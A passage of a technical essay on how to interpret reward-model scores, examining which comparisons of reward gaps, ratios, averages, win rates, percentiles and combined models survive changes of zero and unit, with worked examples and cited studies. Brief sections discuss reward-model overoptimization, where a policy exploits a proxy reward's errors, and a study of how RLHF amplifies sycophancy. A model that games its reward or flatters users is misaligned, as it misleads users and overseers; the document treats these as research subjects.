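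Saying only that the first prompt's gap is larger than the second's requires less. Multiplying both prompts' scores by the same positive number keeps the first gap, 2.0, larger than the second, 1.0. If the prompts have separate units, the order can reverse. For example, multiplying only the second prompt's scores by 4 makes its gap 4.0. The comparison is valid if the scores represent how reliably judges choose, but treating it as a comparison of quality assumes that judges are equally noisy on both prompts.

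The claim that one reward gap is twice as large as another stays true under the same changes, for the same reason that ratios of temperature differences do. A gap twice as large does not make a win twice as likely, because doubling the gap squares the odds, here from 2.7 to 7.4. When both gaps come from the same prompt, comparing them does not require a unit shared across prompts, and the claim loses its meaning only if the scores give nothing more than an order.

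### Ratios, percentages and signs

A's score of 3.0 is three times B's score of 1.0. Adding 1 to every score, which even the most restrictive of the five cases permits, changes them to 4.0 and 2.0, a ratio of 2. Subtracting 2 from the original scores instead gives 1.0 and −1.0, a ratio of −1.

Percentages have the same problem. On both prompts in the table, the better response scores three times as high as the worse one, so both improvements are 200 percent, although one gap is double the other. Adding 1 to every score changes the improvements to 100 percent and 67 percent.

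The sign of a score also doesn't show whether a response is good or bad, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make zero the border between the two. Developers can give zero a meaning by adding to the loss. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, trains some of its models with an extra term that penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. A negative score then suggests that a response is worse than the one it was paired with, so an excellent response could score below zero if it was paired with a better one.

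The extra term is needed because each network in these models has its own arbitrary zero. The models are ensembles, which train several networks and use the standard deviation of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one network gives two responses 3.0 and 1.0, and another gives them 13.0 and 11.0. The gap is 2.0 in both networks, but the standard deviation of each response's score is 7.1. An interval for the gap built from those separate uncertainties would be very wide. Computing the gap within each network first, and then the standard deviation of the gaps, gives zero.

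Ratios of exponentiated scores are meaningful within a prompt, provided the scores are in logistic units. On prompt 1, e^3.0 / e^1.0 is 7.4, which equals the odds that the higher-scored response is preferred. Adding an offset to all of a prompt's scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Doubling the scores, however, squares it. A ratio such as e^3.0 / e^0.5 isn't meaningful because it compares scores from different prompts, which have unrelated zeros.

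The same method extends to more than two responses. In the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry to rankings, the probability that a response is the best of several is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the first response a probability of 0.64. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to reward scores, but the formula in its appendix divides a response's reward by the sum of the rewards, with no exponentials. Taken literally, it would give these four responses "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The formula makes sense if the reward in it is a strength e^r, and elsewhere the paper notes that models often output the logarithms of strengths.

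### Do trained gaps predict choices?

A meaningful claim can still be false. A 2-point gap in a trained reward model may predict an 88 percent preference that people don't show in practice. Whether they do depends on the model's calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model predicts 0.88 for a hundred pairs and is right about 75 of them, the error for that bin is 0.13.

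*RewardUQ* trained reward models on about 62,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response. For models built on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, two small open language models, the calibration error was below 0.1 with every uncertainty method compared. Most of the smaller models' predictions were near 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident. The conditions were favorable because the researchers had already discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on validation data.

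*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the scores of standard reward models as uncalibrated and without a probabilistic interpretation. The logistic formula does supply an interpretation, but training on the loss does not guarantee that the predicted probabilities hold for new pairs, so they have to be checked for each model.

Accuracy only partly predicts which models pass. Thies and colleagues evaluated the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each prompt has one correct response among four. They left out two models trained by quantile regression because the outputs have no Plackett-Luce interpretation. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but ranking the models by calibration and by accuracy gave different orders. The link between the two was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics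 and precise instruction-following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in those last two areas because a small mistake can ruin a response.

A weaker test estimates the unit from the data instead of assuming that it is already log-odds. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations, fits a slope and an intercept inside the sigmoid on half of its test data and measures calibration on the other half. This checks whether some common unit makes the gaps match the frequencies. Predictions with larger gaps were more accurate, so filtering by gap can remove uncertain ones.

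All these benchmarks supply one verdict per pair, which limits what calibration can establish. Suppose a model predicts 0.75 for each of a hundred pairs. Three in four judges might prefer the higher-scoring response in every pair, or all judges might agree about every pair and the model might have picked the wrong response in 25 of them. The calibration error is about zero in both cases, but only the first supports the claim that the reward gap for a pair measures how people divide over it.

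Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward gaps reflect disagreement among annotators. They used two datasets: MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Setting aside mere ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. A reward model that reflected this disagreement would give divided pairs small gaps. The models trained for the study, and two large published ones, instead gave divided pairs gaps similar to those for pairs with high agreement.

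Even ties got noticeable gaps. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave its own favorite an average probability of 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 where most of them called a tie. The published Skywork model gave 0.84 and 0.76. (The favorite is whichever response the model scores higher, so these averages cannot fall below 0.5.)

Majority voting is part of the problem because it stretches the unit. Suppose each judge independently prefers the first response with probability 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. The majority of three judges then prefers it with probability 0.84, so a model fitted to majority labels should learn a gap of 1.7. The gap grows further with more judges, although nobody's preferences have changed. Dropping the majority vote doesn't completely solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every annotator's label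 separately, the probabilities moved closer to 0.5, to 0.67 and 0.58, but divided pairs still looked much like agreed ones.

A gap's meaning also seems to depend on which system wrote the response. *CHARM* (2025) compared win rates calculated from reward scores with those predicted from the systems' Chatbot Arena ratings. The reward models scored some systems' responses too high, so a lead for one of those systems overstates how often people would choose it.

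*InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and plotted each response's score against its rank. On most prompts the points strayed from the straight line that the paper defines as perfect calibration, and by different amounts. A one-point increase in reward therefore corresponds to a different rise in rank on different prompts. The scores could still share a common unit across prompts, because responses to some prompts may really be more alike than responses to others.

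### "Slightly better" and "much better"

In some datasets, annotators rate how much better the preferred response is. Their ratings are ordered categories, which are hard to use in a formula about reward gaps without inventing numbers for them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three common shortcuts, all of which invent numbers.

The first subtracts a margin, so that the loss becomes −log σ(gap − m). The developers of the Llama 2 language models tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for pairs rated "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". A "significantly better" response must then lead by 3 points to reach the loss that a pair with no margin has at a gap of zero. If the trained model later shows gaps that grow in even steps from one category to the next, those steps reflect the margins the developers chose and are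 not a finding about the annotators. Margins can also come from sources other than annotators. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a method for role-playing chatbots that is separate from the similarly named work above, computes the margin from how much more likely the reward model itself is to generate the chosen response than the rejected one.

The second shortcut weights the loss, for instance by 3, 2 and 1, which changes what the gap represents. If three judges find the first response slightly better and a fourth finds the second significantly better, the weighted votes are tied at 3 to 3. The best-fitting gap is then zero, even though three of the four judges prefer the first response.

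The third replaces the label with a probability, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.75 for a weaker grade. That amounts to setting target gaps of 2.9 and 1.1 by hand.

Afsharrad and colleagues propose estimating the numbers instead. Their model is an ordered logit, in which cut-points divide the line of possible gaps into intervals, one for each category. It treats the annotator's judgment as the gap plus logistic noise, and the interval containing that sum determines the category. The probability of a judgment in category k or lower is σ(ζ_k − gap), where ζ_k is the upper cut-point of category k. Training fits the cut-points and the reward model together.

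For illustration, put the cut-points for the three grades of preference at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for the other response. A gap of 2 then gives these probabilities:

| Judgment | Probability |
|---|---|
| first response significantly better | 0.27 |
| first response better | 0.35 |
| first response slightly better | 0.20 |
| about equal | 0.11 |
| second response better, by any amount | 0.08 |

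Graded data also provide cut-points to compare a gap with. If the noise parameter is free, doubling the scores doubles the cut-points too. Rescaling them together can therefore change whether "this gap is 2" is true, but not whether "this gap exceeds the cut-point for 'better'" is true.

The unit can still change during training. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a solution places every training pair in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and cut-points by any number above 1 lowers the loss further, so no finite solution minimizes the loss. They add a penalty on large cut-points to prevent this. When such a solution exists, the size of a point depends on the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses.

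On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible labels, the jointly trained model predicted the exact label 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time. Models trained with each of the three shortcuts, with cut-points fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1 percent for exact matches and 48.7 percent within one level. Random guessing would be exactly right 14.3 percent of the time, so the gaps from the shortcuts contained little usable information about the grade. The comparison did not include a plain Bradley-Terry model, so it does not show how much information ordinary gaps contain.

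Another of their results shows why the unit matters. On RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and the average gap on wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. They report this smaller gap as an 87 percent reduction in the severity of errors. The error counts can be compared because they depend only on order, but the 87 percent compares points from two separately trained models, whose units may differ. If both models' points are taken as log-odds, confidence in the wrong answers fell from 98 percent to 62 percent, which is a real improvement. But multiplying the ordinal model's scores and cut-points by 7.6 would bring its average wrong gap back to about 3.8 without changing any ranking. Dividing each model's average wrong gap by its average correct gap would remove the unit and show whether the errors shrank or the whole scale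 did.

### Learning strength from relative signals

Graded labels take extra effort to collect. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, instead uses signals that may already exist, such as how long an annotator took or how many annotators agreed. A fast answer often indicates a strong preference, but people differ in speed and long texts take longer to read. A formula that converted seconds into reward points would have to account for both annotator speed and text length.

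ResponseRank avoids the formula by using only the order of the signals within groups of similar comparisons, for example those by one annotator. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an artificial last item with a gap fixed at zero.
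4. Train the reward model so that its gaps make these rankings probable under the Plackett-Luce model, with each comparison's gap as its score.

Every comparison must rank above the artificial item, so the gap, which is the preferred response's score minus the other's, must be positive. In a group with only one comparison, the probability of the correct ranking is e^gap / (e^gap + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

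The method treats response time as an ordinal scale with a separate increasing function for each group, so the training data do not change if one annotator takes twice as long over everything. Because a group can contain comparisons from different prompts, the rankings provide direct evidence about whether a gap on one prompt is larger than a gap on another. Choices alone support such a claim only if we assume a common unit. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of differences determine utilities up to a linear transformation.

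In simulations with known utilities and artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley-Terry training. To test whether it had learned the sizes of gaps, Kaufmann and colleagues correlated the absolute true gaps with the absolute predicted ones. This correlation stays the same when all utilities u become 2u + 5, whereas calibration error changes. Computing the correlation requires the true utilities, which real datasets lack.

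Results on real preferences depended heavily on which signal of preference strength was used. On MultiPref, averaged over 30 training runs, rankings by annotator agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Annotators' own labels of a preference as clear or slight added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly, possibly because annotators were also answering other questions during the timed period. RewardBench 2 checks which response scores highest, so the gain from agreement shows that information about preference strength helps a model order responses correctly, but it is only indirect evidence that the gaps between scores are the right size.

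### How reliably, or how much

Agreement, the most successful of those signals, measures how many people prefer a response, while the stated grades are closer to measuring how strongly they prefer it. A reward gap can be read either way, but evidence that it reflects how many people prefer a response does not establish that it reflects how strongly they prefer it.

If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly every judge will choose the clean one. The Bradley-Terry gap may therefore be 4 points or more, but hardly anyone would call the clean answer much better. If the judges instead compare a blunt answer and a gentle one to a question about a failing marriage, and half strongly prefer the blunt answer while half strongly prefer the gentle one, the gap is zero even though every judge thinks the choice matters.

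The second pattern is common in real data. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. They traced most disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts rather than mistakes. For such pairs, a small gap reflects division within the population and doesn't measure how strongly its members feel.

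A collection of reward functions can represent preference frequencies without using gaps. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train the functions so that the share ranking one response above another matches the share of annotators who do. If 88 percent of the functions rank A first, the collection reproduces the same frequency as a 2-point gap. Only the order within each function counts, so one could apply a different increasing transformation to each function without changing that frequency. Halpern and colleagues also point out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same frequencies. An 88 percent preference may mean that 88 percent of people always choose A, or that everyone chooses A 88 percent of the time.

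The logistic model links the two readings by assuming that all judges see the same difference with the same amount of noise, so a larger difference produces more agreement. Graded labels can conflict with that assumption. In the ordered logit above, "slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, and no gap gives it a probability above 0.25. The model therefore cannot represent a preference that is slight and nearly unanimous, like the one about the spelling mistake. Raising that ceiling to 0.9 would take an interval almost 6 points wide. If such preferences are common, a single number cannot measure both the reliability and the size of a preference, and separating them requires other evidence, such as what people would pay for the better response.

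Large gaps pose a problem even if the logistic model is exactly right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that responses that agree with the user can win comparisons with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still have a lower average reward than responses that disagree. For example, suppose every disagreeing response scores 0, while 95 percent of agreeing responses score 3 and the other 5 percent score −100. An agreeing response beats a disagreeing one about 90 percent of the time, but the agreeing responses average −2.15. If the bad ones scored −20 instead, the average would be +1.85. A response scoring −20 would already win only about one in 485 million comparisons against a disagreeing response, so no realistic amount of preference data could distinguish −20 from −100.

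## Average rewards

A reward gap compares two responses to one prompt. To compare two systems, developers usually average each system's scores over a set of prompts. In the four-score table, system A averages 1.75 and system B averages 1.25. Although every prompt has its own arbitrary zero, A's lead of 0.5 reflects a difference between the systems, provided that both answered the same prompts.

### Why the offsets cancel

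Let A_i and B_i be the two systems' scores on prompt i, for i from 1 to n. If we add an offset c_i to both scores on each prompt, the difference between the means becomes

(1/n) Σ (A_i + c_i) − (1/n) Σ (B_i + c_i) = (1/n) Σ (A_i − B_i).

Each offset adds c_i/n to both means, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. "A leads by 0.5 points on average" is therefore meaningful in the single-shift and prompt-offsets cases. Multiplying every score by the same positive number a multiplies the difference by a, which changes its size but not its sign. "A has the higher average" is therefore meaningful in those cases and also under a common rescaling.

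In the table, adding 10 to both scores on prompt 2 raises the averages to 6.75 and 6.25. The difference is still 0.5, but the ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.08, so nobody should call A "40 percent better". Tripling the scores on prompt 2 instead gives averages of 2.25 and 2.75, which puts B ahead. This change is admissible if prompts have separate units. A leads by 2.0 on prompt 1 and trails by 1.0 on prompt 2, and the tripling turns that 1.0 into 3.0. If A led on both prompts, no change of units could reverse the order. (Whether a point should count equally on every prompt is a question about what fixes the unit, which a later section takes up.)

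Average rewards behave like the height-and-weight totals in Suppes and Zinnes, with prompts corresponding to the two quantities and systems to the people.

The offsets cancel only if each prompt has the same weight in both averages. If A's average gives prompt i the weight v_i and B's gives it w_i, the offsets contribute Σ (v_i − w_i)c_i to the difference, which is zero for every possible set of offsets only if v_i = w_i for every prompt. Suppose A answers prompt 1 three times and prompt 2 once, while B answers each prompt once. Pooling all the responses gives prompt 1 a weight of 3/4 for A and 1/2 for B, so the offsets don't cancel. Averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives each prompt a weight of 1/2 for both systems. If one system's answer is missing because it timed out, the prompt has to be dropped for both.

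When two systems answer entirely different prompts, the order of their averages is arbitrary. If A answers only prompt 1 and B only prompt 2, A leads by 3.0 to 1.5, but adding 10 to every reward for prompt 2 puts B ahead by 11.5 to 3.0. *Poolwise* tested how much this matters for released reward models. It gave each of five language models one of four prompt sets (longer prompts, shorter prompts or one of two groups of topics), ranked the five by average reward, and repeated this for 20 assignments of prompt sets to models. For four of the twelve reward models, the ranking never differed from the one based on all the prompts. For the worst reward model, it differed in 12 of the 20 assignments.

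Offsets may not explain all of those changes, since one language model may really be better than another on short prompts and worse on long ones. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score did not clearly improve agreement with a larger judge model. There is more direct evidence that prompt length affects scores. In one of the paper's checks, all 17 released reward models gave lower average scores to responses on longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human helpfulness ratings did not clearly differ.

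The same problem affects graphs of average reward during training. Each training step usually uses a new batch of prompts, so part of the change in average reward between steps comes from the change in prompts. Scoring the policy on one fixed set of prompts avoids this, as the Rufus-Air developers did every five steps.

### Single averages, spreads and medians

The average score of a single system does depend on the offsets, and by choosing them we can change A's average of 1.75 to any number. The average for the small model OPT-350M rose from −2.89 to −1.15. This rise of 1.74 points could reflect a change in the model if both versions answered the same prompts, but the −1.15 alone gives no information about its responses.

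People also use the spread of scores to judge how consistent a system is. A's two scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 and B's have one of 0.25, so B looks steadier. If we add 2.5 to both scores on prompt 2, A scores 3.0 on both prompts and B scores 1.0 and 4.0. The standard deviations become 0 and 1.5, so A looks steadier. The share of the total variance that lies between prompts also depends on these offsets. It is 29 percent in the original table, zero if we add 1 to prompt 2, and 97 percent if we add 10. *Poolwise* gives the general result that suitable offsets can produce any share from 0 up to, but not including, 100 percent.

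The spread of the per-prompt differences is meaningful, because the offsets have already cancelled. In the table the differences are 2.0 and −1.0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, whatever the offsets. A paired significance test works from these differences, so it gives the same result for every choice of offsets. If a test treats the two columns of scores as separate samples, its result depends on the offsets, and large ones can increase the spread so much that the test misses a real lead.

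Prompt offsets can reverse a comparison of medians but not a comparison of means, although Stevens allowed medians even for ordinal scales. Suppose a third prompt gives A 2.0 and B 1.8. A's scores are then 3.0, 0.5 and 2.0, with a median of 2.0, and B's are 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8, with a median of 1.5. Subtracting 10 from both scores on the third prompt changes the medians to 0.5 and 1.0, so B now leads. The difference between the means stays the same because it equals the mean of the differences on each prompt. This isn't true of medians, since an offset can change which prompt's score is in the middle.

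Taking the differences first fixes this too. They are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.2, and their median is 0.2 whatever the offsets. With an odd number of prompts and no ties, the sign of this median also stays the same if each prompt's scores are rescaled to a different unit, because the median is positive exactly when A scores higher on more than half the prompts. With an even number, the usual median averages the two middle differences, and changing the unit on one prompt can reverse its sign.

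### Win rates, percentiles and standardized scores

Several other summaries tolerate more ambiguity than a mean does, but each discards some information.

The simplest is the win rate, the share of prompts on which A's response scores higher. It needs only the order of the scores within each prompt, so it is meaningful in all five cases. In the table it is 50 percent, because A's lead of 2.0 counts the same as B's lead of 1.0. Win rates may also fail to rank more than two systems, because they can form a cycle, which averages cannot. If the orders on three prompts, from best to worst, are ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three.

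Developers can also skip the scores and measure how often judges prefer one system's responses to another's. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that this win rate does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. It requires only that the data determine the probability of each preference for the kinds of responses the systems produce.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that every evaluation based on preference data alone should be a form of win rate. They impose two conditions. For one prompt and one response from each system, the evaluation must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that judges prefer the first response. For a mixture of prompts, responses or opponents, it must be the average of its values for the parts, weighted by how common they are. They prove that the only measures that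 meet both conditions are averages of h(probability of winning) against a chosen opponent.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the difference in average reward belongs to this family, with h equal to the log-odds. A's lead of 0.5 is its average log-odds of beating B. Its average probability of beating B is 57 percent, since the probabilities on the two prompts are 0.88 and 0.27. Converting the average log-odds directly into a probability would give σ(0.5), or 62 percent, which is wrong.

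The theorem leaves the choice of h open, and this choice can decide which system ranks higher. If A leads by 4 points on one prompt and trails by 1.5 on each of two others, its average lead is 0.33 points, but judges would prefer its responses only 45 percent of the time. Log-odds give more weight to near-certain wins. Moving from a probability of 0.98 to 0.998 adds 2.3 points, while moving from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 0.8. Anyone arguing for average reward over win rate therefore has to justify giving near-certain wins this extra weight.

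Strength of preference can also be lost when several people judge the same prompt. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population choosing between an option and an alternative that everyone values at 0. The option is worth 1 to 70 percent of people and −M to the rest. If M is 10, the option's average utility is −2.3, but under Bradley-Terry noise it still wins 51 percent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the option slightly above the alternative, so averaging rewards instead of counting wins doesn't recover the lost information.

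They also prove that the problem disappears if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, since the majority then chooses the option with the higher average utility. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If A's leads are spread symmetrically around their mean, the system with the higher average reward also has the higher win rate. This can fail when one system has a few large leads and the other has many small ones.

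A percentile compares a response with a reference policy's responses to the same prompt. If 80 of 100 reference responses score lower, the response is at the 80th percentile. Percentiles depend only on order, so they too are meaningful in all five cases, but the choice of reference policy affects them. Suppose a reference policy gives four responses to each prompt, scoring 0, 0.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on prompt 1 and 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 on prompt 2. A gets percentiles of 100 and 75, and B gets 50 and 100, so A leads on average by 87.5 to 75. If the best reference response to prompt 1 had scored only 0.8, B would lead by 100 to 87.5, because both systems would get 100 on that prompt and percentiles cannot distinguish responses that beat every reference response.

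Replacing scores with percentiles also changes how much each prompt counts, because the relation between score and rank varies from prompt to prompt, as *InfAlign* found.

A standardized score keeps some information about distance. It subtracts the reference policy's mean score on the prompt, m, and divides by the standard deviation of its scores there, s. If a prompt's scores change from r to ar + c, the standardized score becomes

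[(ar + c) − (am + c)] / (as) = (r − m) / s,

so it tolerates separate units for each prompt. It doesn't tolerate an arbitrary increasing function. The cost is that every prompt gets the same spread. If the reference scores have a standard deviation of 2 on prompt 1 and 0.5 on prompt 2, A's lead of 2.0 shrinks to 1.0 and B's lead of 1.0 grows to 2.0, so B comes out ahead. That is a correction if the reference responses really differ equally in quality on both prompts. If the responses to prompt 2 are all about equally good, standardizing magnifies trivial differences. Using the two systems' own responses as the reference gives +1 and −1 on every prompt, which amounts to counting wins.

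| Measure | Cases in which "A comes out ahead" is meaningful | What the measure discards |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | single shift, prompt offsets, common rescaling | how many prompts each system wins |
| Difference in mean standardized scores | all except order only | differences between prompts in how much responses vary |
| Difference in mean percentiles | all five | distances between scores, and leads above the best reference response |
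| Win rate | all five | the size of every lead |

### Reward against distance from the starting policy

One well-known kind of graph plots average reward against how far training has moved a policy from where it started. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used it to study what happens when a policy exploits the errors of an imperfect reward model. In place of human judges they used a large "gold" reward model, whose preferences served as training labels for smaller "proxy" models. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. (KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and doesn't involve rewards.)

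The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N sampling, the curve followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed R(d) = d(α − β log d), with constants α and β that depend on the proxy.

Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. When every point on a curve uses the same prompts, this shift also removes the effect of any prompt offsets. A negative score then means that the policy is worse on average than the starting policy.

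The position of the peak doesn't depend on the unit of the gold scores. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and doubling the gold scores doubles both constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, doubling leaves the peak at d = 2.5 and raises its height from 1.25 to 2.5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which also depends only on the ratio of α to β. The rise, the fall and the location of the peak are therefore meaningful under prompt offsets with a common rescaling.

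The peak can move if each prompt has its own unit. The labels in this experiment can't rule that out, because the gold model always marked its higher-scoring response as preferred. Another gold model that ranked the responses to every prompt in the same order, but with different distances between their scores, would have produced the same labels and proxies, and possibly a different curve.

The height of a curve needs more careful interpretation. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. If they computed that variance over responses to many prompts, it depends on the offsets. Their gold curves can still be compared with each other because they all use the same gold model, but a height of 1.5 in this paper might not represent the same improvement as 1.5 in another.

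Claims about the distance between the proxy and gold curves also depend on matching the two models' units. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its predicted probabilities best fitted the gold model's on held-out data. They reported that the gap between the curves was nearly the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Suppose the proxy and gold gains were 3 and 1 for one policy and 2.5 and 0.5 for the other. Both gaps would be 2, but doubling the proxy's scores would make them 5 and 4.5. Gao and colleagues' finding that the larger policy gained less gold reward doesn't depend on matching units, because it uses only the gold model.

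The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. Instead of a reward score, it plotted the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates too, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A win rate needs no choice of zero or unit. But a win rate can't fall below 0, and the formula eventually falls without limit, so the fit can hold only over a restricted range.

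In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) kept the gold score and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. They measured each gain from the starting policy's average score on the same prompt, then divided all gains by one fixed standard deviation. Subtracting each prompt's average removes the prompt offsets from both the mean and the spread. Dividing by a single number keeps all gains in the same unit, whereas dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation would have changed the prompts' relative weights.

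Their theory also has consistent units. They model the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than s√(2K) on average. For K = 2, the limit is two standard deviations. Rescaling the scores multiplies the gain and this limit by the same number. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit, which grows like √(log M).

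In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, a percentage that doesn't change with the zero or the unit of the gains. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80.3 percent, which is strong evidence against it. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so for this proxy it is hard to tell from the data which of the two fits better.

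### Routing prompts by expected reward

A company with several language models may want to send each prompt to the one that will answer it best, or to a cheaper one when the difference is small. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, do this by predicting the average reward each language model would earn on a prompt before it has written anything. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models, averaged the scores, and trained a separate linear predictor for each language model on a numerical representation of the prompt. The router picks the language model i with the largest value of

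predicted reward of i on prompt x − λ · cost of i,

where λ converts cost into reward points.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues acknowledge that comparison data don't determine the expected reward, because the expected reward includes an arbitrary offset for each prompt. The routing rule still works, because the offset shifts every language model's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount, so the same model still has the largest value. If cost doesn't matter, the rule also works when each prompt has its own unit, because it never compares scores from different prompts.

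When the router also weighs cost, scores on different prompts need a common unit again. Suppose A and B in the four-score table are the available language models, the scores are their expected rewards, and B's extra cost is worth 1.5 points. B leads by only 1.0 on prompt 2, so the router sends that prompt to A. If we triple the scores on prompt 2 alone, B's lead becomes 3.0 and the router chooses B. Rescaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the router's choices as long as λ is rescaled to match, as with the penalty weight β in reinforcement learning.

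The offsets must also affect every predictor in the same way. Hasanaliyev and colleagues use ridge regression, in which the predictions are a weighted sum of the training scores. If two predictors train on the same prompts with the same penalty, the difference between their predictions equals what the method would predict from the differences in scores, so the offsets cancel. If they train on different prompts, any error in predicting the offsets can favor one language model over the other. Adding a language model requires only one new predictor, which is an advantage of the method. To keep that advantage, a developer should score the new model on the original training prompts.

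The reported accuracy of the predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the offsets. The predictors explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in expected reward across prompts with one reward model, and 22 to 44 percent with another. Adding 1,000 points to the reward on every coding prompt would give the predictors an easy pattern to learn and push these figures towards 100 percent, without changing which language model is best on any prompt. Accuracy in predicting the difference in expected reward between two language models would not depend on the offsets.

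Two other tests concern differences. Predicted rewards were about as accurate as classifiers trained separately for each pair of language models at identifying which model would score higher on a prompt. The router also achieved better combinations of reward and cost than sending every prompt to one language model. With two of the three reward models, it beat a rule that knew each prompt's category and used the language model with the best average reward in that category. Because the same reward models supplied the training targets and the test scores, these results show that the router finds high-scoring responses, but not that people prefer them. On multiple-choice questions, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the router came close to the category-based rule. The average reward there is the share of correct answers, so the problem of zeros and units doesn't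 arise.

Even for a single prompt, the highest average need not belong to the language model that usually writes the best response. If one scores 0 nine times in ten and 30 the tenth time, it averages 3, but it loses nine comparisons in ten to another that always scores 2. Hasanaliyev and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a bound for better-behaved scores. If each language model's scores on the prompt have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation s, the one with the higher average wins with probability at least

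1 − e^(−gap² / (4s²)).

A gap of two standard deviations guarantees a win rate of at least 63 percent. If the scores are normally distributed, the win rate is 92 percent. The bound depends only on the gap divided by the standard deviation, so it is the same in any unit.

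## Combining several reward models

Developers often score a response with several reward models and combine the scores into one number. When the models all measure the same quality, they form an ensemble, and developers hope the models' errors differ. In other cases, the models measure separate attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or represent different groups of people. Each model has its own offset on every prompt and perhaps its own unit. These can change independently of the other models' offsets and units, as with height and weight in Suppes and Zinnes.

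### Minimum, mean and median

Suppose two models score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.75 |

A cautious developer might rank responses by their lowest score, a rule that *DMoERM* (2024) calls worst-case optimization. If model 1 scores two responses 2.0 and 1.0, and model 2 scores them 0.0 and 0.5, the minimums are 0.0 and 0.5, so the second response wins. Adding 3 to both of model 2's scores changes the minimums to 2.0 and 1.0, so the first response wins, although the difference between the two responses is unchanged within each model. The mean favors the first response by 0.25 in both cases, because the offset raises both means equally.

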